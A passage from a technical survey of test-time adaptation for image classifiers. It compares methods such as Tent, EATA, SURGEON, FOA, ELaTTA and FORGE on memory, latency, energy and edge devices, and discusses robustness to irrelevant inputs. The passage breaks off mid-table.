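Ma and colleagues ran all three methods on the same networks, without resets. Their ResNet-50 had been trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of images to make a network more robust. They averaged its errors over ten orders of the ImageNet-C corruptions, and used batches of 64 images for ImageNet-C and 200 for CIFAR-10-C.

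| Method | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50: error | Activations | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28: error | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 74.4% | 196 MB | 43.5% | 125 MB |
| Recomputed statistics | 60.5% | 196 MB | 20.4% | 125 MB |
| Tent | 55.2% | 2,714 MB | 18.6% | 1,762 MB |
| CoTTA | 54.4% | 5,317 MB | 16.2% | 3,697 MB |
| MECTA | 70.1% | 651 MB | 19.5% | 348 MB |
| EcoTTA | 54.2% | 1,503 MB | 16.8% | 1,200 MB |
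| SURGEON, all weights | 55.5% | 1,125 MB | 18.1% | 325 MB |
| SURGEON, normalisation layers only | 55.2% | 912 MB | 17.8% | 242 MB |

SURGEON matched Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C with a third of the activation memory when it trained only normalisation layers. But recomputing the normalisation statistics alone, which stores nothing for training, provided about three quarters of the accuracy gain. The remaining 5 points required more than 700 MB, even with SURGEON.

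MECTA used the least memory of the training methods on ImageNet-C, but its error was higher than that of recomputing statistics. Its results also varied widely with the order of the corruptions (standard deviation 10.5 points). These figures come from a team with a competing method, so they may understate MECTA's performance.

Discarding activations can improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, SURGEON had an error of 18.1%, compared with 18.9% for training all the weights without discarding activations. Ma and colleagues suggest that SURGEON reduces error accumulation by suppressing unnecessary updates in less important layers.

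Song and colleagues count weights as well as activations and use batches of 32 on ImageNet-C, so their memory figures are not comparable with those in the table. With an ordinary ResNet-50, EcoTTA needed 438 MB with four modules (64.6% error) and 747 MB with five (63.4%), compared with 1,486 MB for Tent (66.2%) and 3,132 MB for CoTTA (62.6%).

EcoTTA also stayed stable when Song and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream 100 times, about 15 million images in all. It eventually got worse without the term that holds the features near their original values, so saving memory was not enough to keep the model stable.

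EcoTTA still depends on batch statistics. When it received CIFAR-100-C images one at a time, its error was 99.0%, compared with 69.7% for the unadapted model. Blending in the stored statistics reduced EcoTTA's error to 51.8%.

### Where the time goes

The backward pass through a convolution computes two gradients, one for its input and one for its weights, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Tent needs only the input gradient, so it roughly doubles the arithmetic of prediction, while training every weight roughly triples it. According to Maharana and colleagues, continual methods usually use only one forward and one backward pass per batch, but several popular ones use more.

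For one ImageNet photograph, Ma and colleagues count 4.1 billion operations for a ResNet-50 prediction, 8.2 billion for Tent and 103.7 billion for CoTTA. Most of CoTTA's operations come from its teacher classifying altered copies of the photograph. SURGEON saves memory but needs more operations than Tent, partly because it makes an extra pass to compute its importance scores. It needs 13.4 billion when it trains all the weights and 9.7 billion when it trains only the normalisation layers.

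The filters in EATA and ETA may save no computation in practice, although they should avoid much of the backward pass. Sreeram and colleagues found that PyTorch, the software library they used, computes gradients for the excluded images anyway. ETA took 97.7 milliseconds per batch and Tent took 97.1. The filters save time only if the software is written to skip the gradient computation for excluded images, or if a whole batch fails the filters and the method skips the update.

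The table shows how much of the delay comes before the prediction and how much comes after it, for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card. SHOT-IM is SHOT without its pseudo-labels.

| Method | Time until the prediction | Further time until the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.7 ms | 0 ms |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.0 ms | 0 ms |
| Tent | 41.1 ms | 56.1 ms |
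| SHOT-IM | 41.1 ms | 79.8 ms |
| DeYO | 41.1 ms | 88.6 ms |
| CMF | 41.1 ms | 119.0 ms |
| SAR | 41.1 ms | 154.1 ms |

All these methods predict first and train afterwards, so predictions for a single batch arrive almost as quickly as without adaptation. If batches arrive several seconds apart, the training finishes between them and causes no delay. On a continuous stream, it delays every later batch. MEMO trains before it predicts, so all of its training time delays the prediction.

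These times exclude the wait for a full batch. A camera recording 30 frames per second takes about 2.1 seconds to collect 64 frames, much longer than any delay in the table. An application that needs an answer for every frame therefore has to use small batches or build each batch partly from earlier frames.

### When slow methods miss training batches

In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) tested 15 methods on a stream where a new batch arrives as soon as an unadapted model could have processed the last one. If a method takes k times as long as the unadapted model, with k rounded up to a whole number, it can adapt to only one batch in k. The most recently adapted version of the model classifies the others.

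Tent adapted to one in every 3 batches. The slowest method, DDA, uses an image-generating model to remove the corruption from each input and could process one in every 810. The table shows errors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the model reset before each corruption.

| Method | Stream waits | Stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Recomputed statistics | 68.5% | 68.5% |
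| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

SAR outperformed Tent and SHOT when the stream paused for adaptation, but fell behind both without the pauses. MEMO and DDA lost almost all of their advantage. EATA remained the best method, including when Alfarra and colleagues slowed the stream by factors of 2 to 16. They attribute this to its quick filtering, but Sreeram and colleagues' timings suggest that EATA's higher accuracy per update matters more.

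Methods that store images in a memory can lose accuracy both because they have fewer batches to learn from and because they have fewer images to choose from. On a class-correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, RoTTA's error rose from 26.5% to 49.0%, above the unadapted model's 43.5%.

Missing batches can also slow error accumulation. When Alfarra and colleagues ran the ImageNet-C corruptions one after another without resets, Tent and SHOT got worse along the stream if they adapted to every batch. When a faster stream forced them to make fewer updates, they declined less and became competitive with EATA and SAR. An operator could get the same protection by deliberately adapting to only some batches, although this does not remove the cause of the accumulation.

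The test is lenient toward slow methods in one respect, because it ignores the memory and compute that a second copy of the model would need to classify the skipped batches while the first copy is training. A small device may not have the memory or processing power to run both.

### Tempora's three kinds of deadline

*Tempora* (Sreeram et al., ICML 2026) uses one model, measures time in milliseconds, and scores methods under three kinds of time limit.

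With hard deadlines, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the newest one can wait in a buffer. If another arrives before the model is free, it replaces the waiting batch, which then counts as wrong. Let α be the share of batches that the model processes, a its accuracy on them, and a₀ the accuracy of an unadapted model that keeps up with the stream. The adapted model's overall score is αa, so it beats the unadapted model only if

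a > a₀ / α

If the model misses half the batches, α is 0.5 and its accuracy on the rest must be more than double a₀. With a source model at 18% accuracy, the adapted model would only have to exceed 36%, which is possible. With a source model at 55%, it would have to exceed 110%, so no method could make up for the missed batches.

With soft deadlines, every batch gets an answer but late answers count for less. A user submits the next batch as soon as the previous prediction arrives. If the extra wait is d, the allowed time is T and an unadapted model takes λ, a correct answer is worth

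κ = 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

A correct answer has a value of 1 with no extra wait and one half when the total wait equals T. Sreeram and colleagues set λ at 39.9 ms. Tent adds about 57 ms to the user's wait, so a correct answer keeps 15% of its value with T = 50 ms and 94% with T = 1,000 ms.

The third kind of limit is on the total extra time. The method adapts until it reaches the limit, and the model then stays fixed for the remaining batches.

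The main tests covered nine methods with a ResNet-50 on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. The table shows average scores in percent under some of the 16 time limits. The hard-deadline columns give the interval between batches, and the budget applies to each corruption separately.

| Method | No time limit | Hard, 40 ms | Hard, 80 ms | Hard, 160 ms | Soft, T = 50 ms | Soft, T = 1,000 ms | Budget, 8 s |
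|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 16.6 | 34.9 | 42.9 | 6.5 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 18.7 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 7.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 11.5 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 3.8 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 7.8 | 16.6 | 35.5 | 2.7 | 38.0 | 36.6 |

Without time limits, CMF came first on 10 of the 15 corruptions. Under time limits, it lost 211 of 240 comparisons, by an average of 15 points, and in 79 of them it scored below the unadapted model. ETA never came first without a limit but won 103 of the timed comparisons. Recomputed statistics tended to win when the time limit was shortest.

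Under hard deadlines, the ordinary ranking is close to the timed ranking only when the interval is long enough. The average correlation between the two was −0.19 at the shortest interval, which would give an unadapted model just enough time to run, and 0.97 when the interval was four times as long.

When batches arrived about as fast as an unadapted model could process them, Tent beat that model by 20 points in the study by Alfarra and colleagues but fell slightly below it in *Tempora*. The studies differ mainly in how they handle batches that arrive while Tent is training. Alfarra and colleagues have a second model answer these batches, whereas *Tempora* counts them as wrong. Whether a device can run a second copy of the model may therefore matter more than which adaptation method it uses.

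The smallest time budgets produced the worst scores, partly because of how the test freezes the model. With one second per corruption, Tent adapted to about 18 of 781 batches, and its accuracy on the rest was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Tent had discarded the source model's stored normalisation statistics, so the frozen model relied on averages from those few batches. When Sreeram and colleagues kept the source statistics in ETA, its score on brightened images rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Continuing to recompute the statistics from each batch would also have avoided the failure, and would have taken about one millisecond per batch.

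The full study made more than 750 timed evaluations of 11 methods, and the methods' rankings changed with every network, dataset and device. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, the unadapted model scored 55.5%, while none of the eight methods that use gradients scored above 29% at the shortest interval between batches. On ImageNet-V2, Tent took extra time without improving the accuracy of a ResNet-50, which scored 63.2% without adaptation and 62.9% with Tent.

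*Tempora* restarted the methods for every corruption, presented classes in random order, and ran each test once with default settings. It therefore measures the effect of delay but not how time limits affect error accumulation over a long stream. The best evidence on that question is the shorter continual test by Alfarra and colleagues.

### Energy

Energy use is harder to assess because the main results of these studies are in bytes, operations or seconds, not joules. Sreeram and colleagues give a battery-powered drone as an example of a limited budget but measure the budget as processing time.

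If the graphics card draws the same power throughout, their timings suggest that Tent uses roughly 2.5 times as much energy per batch as the unadapted model, and CMF roughly 4.1 times. The true ratios could be higher or lower, because training moves more data to and from memory than prediction does, and a device uses some power while idle.

Operation counts are a weaker guide because they can understate running time. Tent needs twice as many operations as prediction alone but took 2.5 times as long. To compare methods for a battery-powered camera, an operator would need to measure the energy used per image on the actual device, including the energy used by the camera itself and during idle time between batches. Measuring a larger unadapted model in the same way would show whether the energy is better used for adaptation or for a stronger classifier.

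## Can adaptation run on phones, single-board computers and microcontrollers?

Small devices can adapt a model, but most cannot do it by backpropagation. *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation* (Corti, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi Zero, a single-board computer with 512 MB of memory, ran out of memory even with small batches when Jia, Kwon and colleagues tried entropy minimisation on it.

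Quantisation also limits adaptation on small devices. Developers usually quantise a network before installing it on such a device, which means storing its weights and layer outputs as small integers, typically of 8 bits. The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient that passes through it vanishes. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, add that some specialised chips have hard-coded weights.

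Microcontrollers have only kilobytes of working memory and usually run software that has no code for computing gradients. *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 system that trained a quantised network within 256 KB by updating only some layers. That system had to add back the gradient calculations and optimiser state that ordinary prediction software leaves out.

### TinyTTA's early exits

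*TinyTTA* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) kept backpropagation but reduced its memory use with early exits. An early exit is a small classifier attached partway through a network, so the network can give an answer without running its remaining layers. TinyTTA combines several exits into an ensemble.

Exits save memory because a gradient from an exit passes only through the layers before it. Suppose a network has four parts, and training each one requires 100 KB of activations. To train all four parts from a loss at the end of the network, the device must store all 400 KB at once. If each part trains only on the loss at its own exit, the device can train one part and discard its activations before starting the next, so it needs about 100 KB at a time.

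Jia and colleagues ran TinyTTA on an STM32H747 microcontroller. Rehan and colleagues call it the only earlier adaptation method validated on such a chip. The drawback is that the developer must change the network and train the exits before deployment.

For devices that can run backpropagation, *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation via Decoupled BN Update For Edge Devices* calculates normalisation statistics from large batches but trains the scale and shift on small ones to save memory.

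### FOA's search over prompts

FOA, the method of Niu, Miao and colleagues, replaces the gradient with trial and error. It adds a prompt, a few extra entries, to the list of image patches that a vision transformer receives. Only the prompt changes. For each batch, FOA tries K versions of the prompt and gives each a score, where lower is better:

v = Σ_x H(x) + λ Σ_i ( ‖μ_i − μ_i⁰‖ + ‖σ_i − σ_i⁰‖ )

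H is the entropy of each prediction. μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of layer i's features over the batch, and μ_i⁰ and σ_i⁰ are the same quantities for ordinary images. The second term penalises prompts that make predictions confident but leave the features unlike those of ordinary images. On ImageNet, 32 unlabelled source images are enough to calculate μ_i⁰ and σ_i⁰.

An algorithm called CMA-ES chooses which prompts to try. It draws them from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves the distribution towards the best ones. Suppose the prompt is a single number and the distribution has a mean of 0. The algorithm draws −1.0, −0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, which score 9.1, 7.4, 6.0 and 6.5 (lower is better). If it gives the best candidate a weight of 2/3 and the runner-up 1/3, the new mean is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1.1 = 0.7. The model uses the predictions it made with the prompt 0.5 for this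 batch, and the algorithm searches around 0.7 for the next. The full algorithm also adjusts the width and shape of the distribution.

FOA then shifts the final features slightly towards the average for ordinary images. With ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and batches of 64, it reached 66.3% accuracy using 832 MB, while Tent reached 59.6% using 5,165 MB. An 8-bit version of FOA reached 63.5%. The paper's headline 24-fold memory reduction relies on an estimate of 208 MB for the 8-bit version, calculated as a quarter of the 32-bit measurement. The measured reduction, with the 32-bit version, is about sixfold.

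The search delays each prediction because every candidate requires a full pass through the network. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives operation counts that imply about 28 passes per image. The paper reports 0.65 seconds for one pass on a Raspberry Pi 5, so each image would take roughly 18 seconds on that device.

### ELaTTA on a Raspberry Pi 5

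ELaTTA, the method of Luo and colleagues, avoids the repeated passes by searching near the end of the network. It runs the image through the main part of the network once to get a list of features z, then looks for a correction:

z′ = z + Vp

The columns of V are the 16 directions in which the features of ordinary images vary most, and p contains 16 numbers. CMA-ES tries 12 versions of p in each of eight rounds and keeps the one with the lowest prediction entropy. The 96 trials run only the final classifier, so together they add less than 1% to the operations of a normal prediction.

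Luo and colleagues ran ViT-Base on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 8 GB of memory, processing one image at a time and restarting the search for each image.

| Measured on the device | Unadapted | ELaTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Time per image | 663 ms | 754 ms |
| Peak memory | 1,081 MB | 1,109 MB |

The accuracy gain depends on how many rounds the search runs. In tests on a graphics card, two rounds changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points, eight rounds raised it by 2.8 points, and ten rounds lowered it below the unadapted model's. The best entropy found never rises with more rounds, so an operator can't use it to tell when the search has gone too far.

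### Estimating a gradient from two passes

Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from differences in the loss. They add a small random change to the trainable weights φ, subtract the same change, and compare the two results:

S = [L(φ + δz) − L(φ − δz)] / 2δ, then φ ← φ − ηSz

Here z is a list of random numbers, δ is the size of the change and η is the learning rate. Each estimate takes two forward passes and doesn't require storing activations.

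Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (3, −1). With z = (1, 1), S is about 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimate is (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. With z = (1, −1), S is about 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The two estimates average to the true gradient, (3, −1), but each one alone is noisy. The noise increases with the number of weights. If z contains independent normal values for d weights, the estimate's squared length is on average d + 2 times that of the true gradient. This is why zeroth-order methods train small add-ons instead of whole networks.

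Luo and colleagues compared FOA and ELaTTA with two zeroth-order methods, ZOA and CAZO. CAZO trains adapters and tracks which of their weights have the steepest gradients. All the results below are for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, run on a graphics card. The number of passes is calculated from the operation counts.

| Method | Accuracy: single images, reset each time | Single images, no resets | Batches of 64, no resets | Passes per image | Peak memory: 1 image / 64 images |
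|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 1 | – |
| FOA | 54.4% | 1.4% | 61.6% | about 28 | 702 / 1,300 MB |
| ZOA | – | 0.06% | 58.5% | – | – / 1,734 MB |
| CAZO | 55.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% | about 41 | 767 / 1,763 MB |
| ELaTTA | 57.8% | 59.8% | 59.5% | about 1 | 696 / 1,290 MB |

Methods without backpropagation can still collapse. FOA and ZOA both worked with batches of 64 but failed almost completely when they adapted to one image at a time and carried the adaptation forward. A single image gives poor estimates of the feature statistics that FOA relies on, and each bad prompt affects the search for the next one. ELaTTA carries forward only 16 numbers, searches again for every image and leaves the network unchanged. SAR, which uses gradients, reached 59.5% accuracy on single images without resets, nearly matching ELaTTA, but needed 2,996 MB of memory.

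ELaTTA's narrow search also limits what it can correct. On low-contrast images in batches of 64, it reached 30.8% accuracy, slightly below the unadapted model's 32.0%, while FOA reached 62.8%. With a ResNet-50 and resets after every image, ELaTTA raised average accuracy only from 12.9% to 15.7%.

### FORGE on a microcontroller

FORGE, from September 2026, adapts convolutional networks after developers have prepared them for a microcontroller. Part of that preparation is to merge, or fold, each batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it:

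W′ = γW / √(σ² + ε) and b′ = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

W′ and b′ are the new weights and offset of the convolution. Folding leaves the outputs unchanged, but the mean μ and variance σ² are no longer separate numbers that a method could replace. With an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the normalisation statistics gained 20.1 points before folding and nothing afterwards.

On the training data, each folded channel's output still has a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ|. FORGE saves these two numbers when the developer folds the layer. During use, it keeps running estimates of the channel's actual mean m and standard deviation s, and corrects every output x:

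x̂ = |γ| (x − m) / s + β

In the earlier example of a foggy channel, FORGE turns an output of 2.5 back into 1, as recomputed batch statistics do. The correction is essentially the same, except that FORGE applies it after the convolution. With either method, wrong predictions cannot reinforce themselves.

Rehan and colleagues tested FORGE on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 with batches of 64.

| Method | ResNet-20 version | Accuracy |
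|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 8-bit, folded | 50.4% |
| FORGE | 8-bit, folded | 71.3% |
| Unadapted | 32-bit | 50.1% |
| Recomputed statistics | 32-bit | 70.7% |
| Tent | 32-bit | 75.0% |

FORGE gained 14.5 points on CIFAR-100-C with the same network and 11.0 points on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet-C with a MobileNetV2. Like other normalisation methods, it slightly reduced accuracy where the model already did well, including on brightened images.

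The researchers then ran the ResNet-20 on an ESP32-S3, a low-cost microcontroller, and measured its energy use with a power profiler.

| Per image | Prediction only | With FORGE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 286.1 ms | 308.0 ms | 21.9 ms |
| Energy | 121.7 mJ | 130.0 mJ | 8.3 mJ (6.8%) |

The running estimates for all 21 layers take up 6.1 KB of working memory, and the saved targets take up another 6.1 KB of permanent storage. Correcting only three layers reduces each figure to 0.9 KB and keeps 93% of the gain. The developer chooses these layers before deployment, using artificial corruptions that are not used in the test.

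"Integer-only" describes the convolutions but not the correction, which uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A chip without floating-point hardware would have to emulate this, which is slower. The claim that FORGE does not raise peak memory also depends on the software already storing layer outputs as 32-bit numbers, which takes 192 KB. Storing them in 8 bits would take 48 KB, but any 32-bit copies FORGE needed would then take extra memory.

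On a real device, images usually arrive one at a time. FORGE handles this by giving each image a weight of only 1/640 in the running estimates. After a sudden change in conditions, the estimates take about 440 images to move halfway to their new values, which is more than two minutes at the measured speed. The accuracy tests treated each corruption as a separate stream, so they do not measure how much this delay reduces accuracy when conditions keep changing.

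FORGE has an optional safeguard that compares the model's average confidence with and without correction at the start of a stream, and keeps the correction only if it raises confidence. In the tests, this prevented every loss of accuracy but also removed much of the gain on harder tasks. The safeguard left the correction on for 12 of 15 corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, 5 on CIFAR-100-C and none on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where correction raised accuracy but lowered confidence. Because the check runs only once per stream, it cannot respond to a later change in conditions.

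### Quantised models: LeanTTA and LQA

*LeanTTA* (2025) also corrects normalisation statistics without gradients, but it carries nothing forward from one input to the next, so errors cannot accumulate between inputs and the method cannot learn from a stream. It suits applications that may have a single unusual input, such as one recording of a rare bird. It adjusts the statistics using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far values lie from their usual mean relative to their normal variation. To save computation, it adapts only selected layers and merges the others with their neighbours. Its tests used a ResNet-18 and a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W. Rehan and colleagues note that it requires batch normalisation layers, so it cannot correct layers that a developer has already folded.

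*LQA* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP, a much larger model. It quantises CLIP's image and text networks and stores features from earlier images in a small memory. When a new image resembles stored examples, LQA uses them to adjust the image's class scores. The memory persists from image to image and can contain mistakes, but clearing it restores the original model.

The memory technique comes from an earlier method, TDA. Averaged over seven datasets, the 8-bit version of LQA reached 65.56% accuracy using 197 MB of memory, and the 4-bit version reached 63.98% using 140 MB. TDA at full precision needed 356 MB, and EATA needed more than 2,700 MB.

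LQA and TDA both average 65.3% accuracy on the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and 38.5% on CIFAR-100-C. The paper lists a higher CIFAR-10-C average for LQA (66.95%, against 65.25% for TDA) because LQA's average includes ordinary images and TDA's does not. The results show that 8-bit quantisation saved 45% of the memory with almost no loss of accuracy.

The LQA paper's title refers to edge devices, but its measurements come from a desktop graphics card, which took 26 ms per image. The paper cites about 350 ms and 2.7 joules per image for unquantised CLIP on a recent phone chip, but it does not include a test of LQA on a phone.

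### Pruned models that no longer adapt

Pruning shrinks a model by removing parts of it. In a September 2026 study, Corti and colleagues found that pruning can leave a network able to learn from labels but much less able to adapt without them. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, at corruption severity 5. They removed up to 94.9% of ResNet-18's weights and up to 45.8% of ViT-Base's, using four pruning methods and one that merges similar channels.

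Each compressed model was adapted twice, with the same weights updated both times. One run used no labels. In that run, ResNet-18 used SAR and ViT-Base used SPA, which rewards agreement between the model's predictions for an image and an altered copy. The other run used the correct labels. The accuracy gap between the two runs widened as compression increased, especially on ImageNet-C. At very high compression, even training with labels failed.

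Small networks trained from scratch with the same number of weights kept more of their ability to adapt than pruned networks did, so size alone does not explain the loss. A developer who tests a pruned model only on ordinary images would miss the problem.

The study identifies two ways in which the gradient fails. One is gradient degeneracy, in which compression makes the predictions so uncertain that the unlabelled loss gives almost no signal. For example, if a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the gradient of the entropy is zero with respect to every class score. The supervised gradient is still −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the others, so labels would still provide a direction for the update.

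In active divergence, the unlabelled gradient is large but points away from the supervised one. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, this happened after only 1% of the weights had been pruned. It was caused by images that the network misclassified confidently enough to pass SAR's filter. When the researchers used the true labels to exclude those images, the cosine similarity between the gradients rose to about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Pruning so little is unlikely to be the main cause, so SAR's loss was probably already a poor guide for the complete network.

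On CIFAR-10-C, the two gradients agreed at first but began to oppose each other at 45% to 65% sparsity with the pruning methods and near 75% with merged channels. At still higher compression, the unlabelled gradient could vanish completely. Agreement was more stable for ViT-Base with SPA, staying weakly positive up to 46% sparsity when the pruning method used sample data to choose what to remove.

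The benefit of FOA, a forward-only method, also shrank towards zero as compression increased. Quantisation may do less harm than pruning. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit layer outputs, FORGE still gained 23.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. When both used 4 bits, it gained 13.3 points, but quantisation alone had cut accuracy on ordinary images from 91.9% to 60.6%.

### Sharing the work between devices

A weak device can use what stronger devices have learned. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Device Collaborative Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced CoLA, in which devices share a store of knowledge from their own adaptation. Mitsuzumi, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-device Collaborative Test-time Adaptation with Zeroth-order Optimization and Model Merging*, combine this approach with the two-pass gradient estimate. Powerful devices adapt by backpropagation and upload their models. The weak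 device then builds its own model from them:

θ = θ₀ + Σ_m w_m (θ_m − θ₀)

θ₀ is the source model and θ_m is the model from device m. The weak device trains only the mixing weights w, with a separate set for each group of network weights. A server first removes small or redundant differences between the models, so the device has fewer numbers to estimate.

For each corruption, the researchers shared 14 models that ROID had adapted to the other corruptions. The table shows error rates.

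| Benchmark and network | Unadapted | CoLA | Two-pass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | 43.5% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | 46.4% | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 61.3% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 60.2% | 57.8% | 54.3% |

Most of the gain came from the shared models. For ViT-B/16, merging without further training already reduced the error to 55.4%. The test conditions favoured sharing, because a device facing Gaussian noise could use models adapted to two similar kinds of noise. With a quantised ViT-B/16, the method reduced the error from 62.7% to 58.8%. The researchers compared memory use but did not run the method on a small device.

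Another option is to send a summary of the images to a more powerful computer. Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026), in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, designed a system of this kind for smart glasses:

1. The glasses summarise how much fine and coarse detail an image contains, using 192 to 708 bytes in place of 150,528.
2. A paired phone or computer uses the summary to estimate which corruptions are present and how strong they are.
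3. It applies the same corruptions to labelled images it already holds, then trains a copy of the model on them.
4. It sends the changed weights back to the glasses.

Training uses correct labels, so the model does not train on its own wrong predictions, but the host must have labelled images. On mixtures of ImageNet corruptions, the system raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 38.0% to 59.3%, compared with 60.9% when the host was given the exact corruptions.

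These results cover only mixtures of ten corruptions that the system was trained to recognise. It would misclassify fog or motion blur as the most similar of the ten, which might reduce accuracy. The summaries also reveal a little about the images. An eavesdropper could tell whether a person was present with 58.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers timed the system on a board with the same class of processor as one commercial pair of smart glasses. The board's work took 38 ms and wireless transfer would take an estimated 140 ms, but a full adaptation took 85 seconds because a laptop had to create the images and train on them. A Samsung Galaxy S23 phone took about five minutes to do the laptop's work. If the wearer walked from a dark room into sunlight, the new weights would arrive long after the change. The accuracy tests restarted from the source model for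 every mixture, so they do not measure how this delay affects accuracy on a changing stream.

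## What happens when the stream contains irrelevant or hostile inputs?

With a fixed model, a strange or malicious image can spoil only its own prediction, because each prediction depends on one input and on weights that never change. If the model adapts by recomputing its normalisation statistics, each image can also affect the predictions for the rest of its batch, and if it updates its weights too, the effect can carry over to later batches. On a shared service, one user's upload could therefore make the model mislabel another user's photograph.

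### How one input changes another's prediction

A single extreme value can distort a batch's statistics. Suppose nine images give a channel evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, so the value 1 normalises to about 1.5. If a tenth image has a value of 20, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 6, so the value 1 normalises to about −0.2. ReLU would then set this feature to zero, although the image that produced it hasn't changed.

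If the network only recomputes its statistics for each batch, bad inputs affect only the current batch. If it trains on them, the damage stays in the weights until later updates or a reset remove it. This damage can also bias the predictions enough to start the feedback loop of self-training, which then continues without more bad inputs.

| Method | Can other images in the batch change a prediction? | Can earlier images change it? |
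|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | No | No |
| MEMO, restarted for every image | No | No |
| Recomputed statistics | Yes | No |
| Tent, EATA or SAR with batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Tent, EATA or SAR with layer normalisation | No | Yes |
| RoTTA | Very little, because its statistics change slowly | Yes |

### Irrelevant images

A classifier has to assign one of its labels to every input, even a picture of a leaf covering the lens. In *SoTTA*, Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how such inputs affect accuracy on the images the model is supposed to classify. They mixed CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5 with an equal number of irrelevant ones and adapted a ResNet-18 to the mixture in batches of 64. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C images alone.

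| Method | Nothing added | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Recomputed statistics | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 52.1% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 54.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| RoTTA | 75.5% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.0% |

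Random noise lowered accuracy by 23.6 points for the method that only recomputes statistics and by 28.9 points for Tent, so contaminated statistics probably caused most of Tent's drop. EATA had the highest accuracy when the stream was clean but the lowest when it contained noise, despite its filters.

Gong and colleagues found that the model was less confident about irrelevant images than about CIFAR-10-C images, and that it assigned many of them to the same few classes. SoTTA uses both differences to choose which images to keep in a memory of 64. It admits an image only if its top predicted probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.99 for ten classes and 0.33 for 1,000. Like NOTE, it also balances the predicted classes in the memory, so noise images that the model classifies as "frog" can't fill it. SoTTA then trains γ and β on the memory, using SAR's search for a flat region of the loss,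 and updates the normalisation statistics as a running average.

Class balance improved accuracy more than the confidence threshold did. With random noise in the stream, flat-region training alone reached 60.5% accuracy. Adding the threshold raised this to 68.7%, adding class balance instead raised it to 77.7%, and adding both raised it to 80.0%. Without flat-region training or class balance, the threshold was harmful, and accuracy was only 34.9% even on the clean stream.

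The filter worked less well when the irrelevant images resembled ordinary ones. SoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.8% on the clean stream and 39.0% with random noise, but 27.9% with CIFAR-100 photographs, about the same as SAR's 27.6%. Gong and colleagues left streams with changing conditions to later work.

### Unknown classes in a changing stream

*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) extends the continual setting to classes the source model never learned. The researchers adapted ViT-B/16 to the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, at severity 5. On average, half the images came from unknown classes, and these had the same corruption as the rest. The model had to classify images from known classes and flag those from unknown ones.

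The table shows accuracy on the known classes, with and without unknown images in the stream. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher "known" score than a random unknown one, which is 50% for guessing. UniEnt, a method from 2024, lowers entropy on images that seem known and raises it on the others.

| Method | Accuracy, known classes only | Accuracy, half unknown | AUC |
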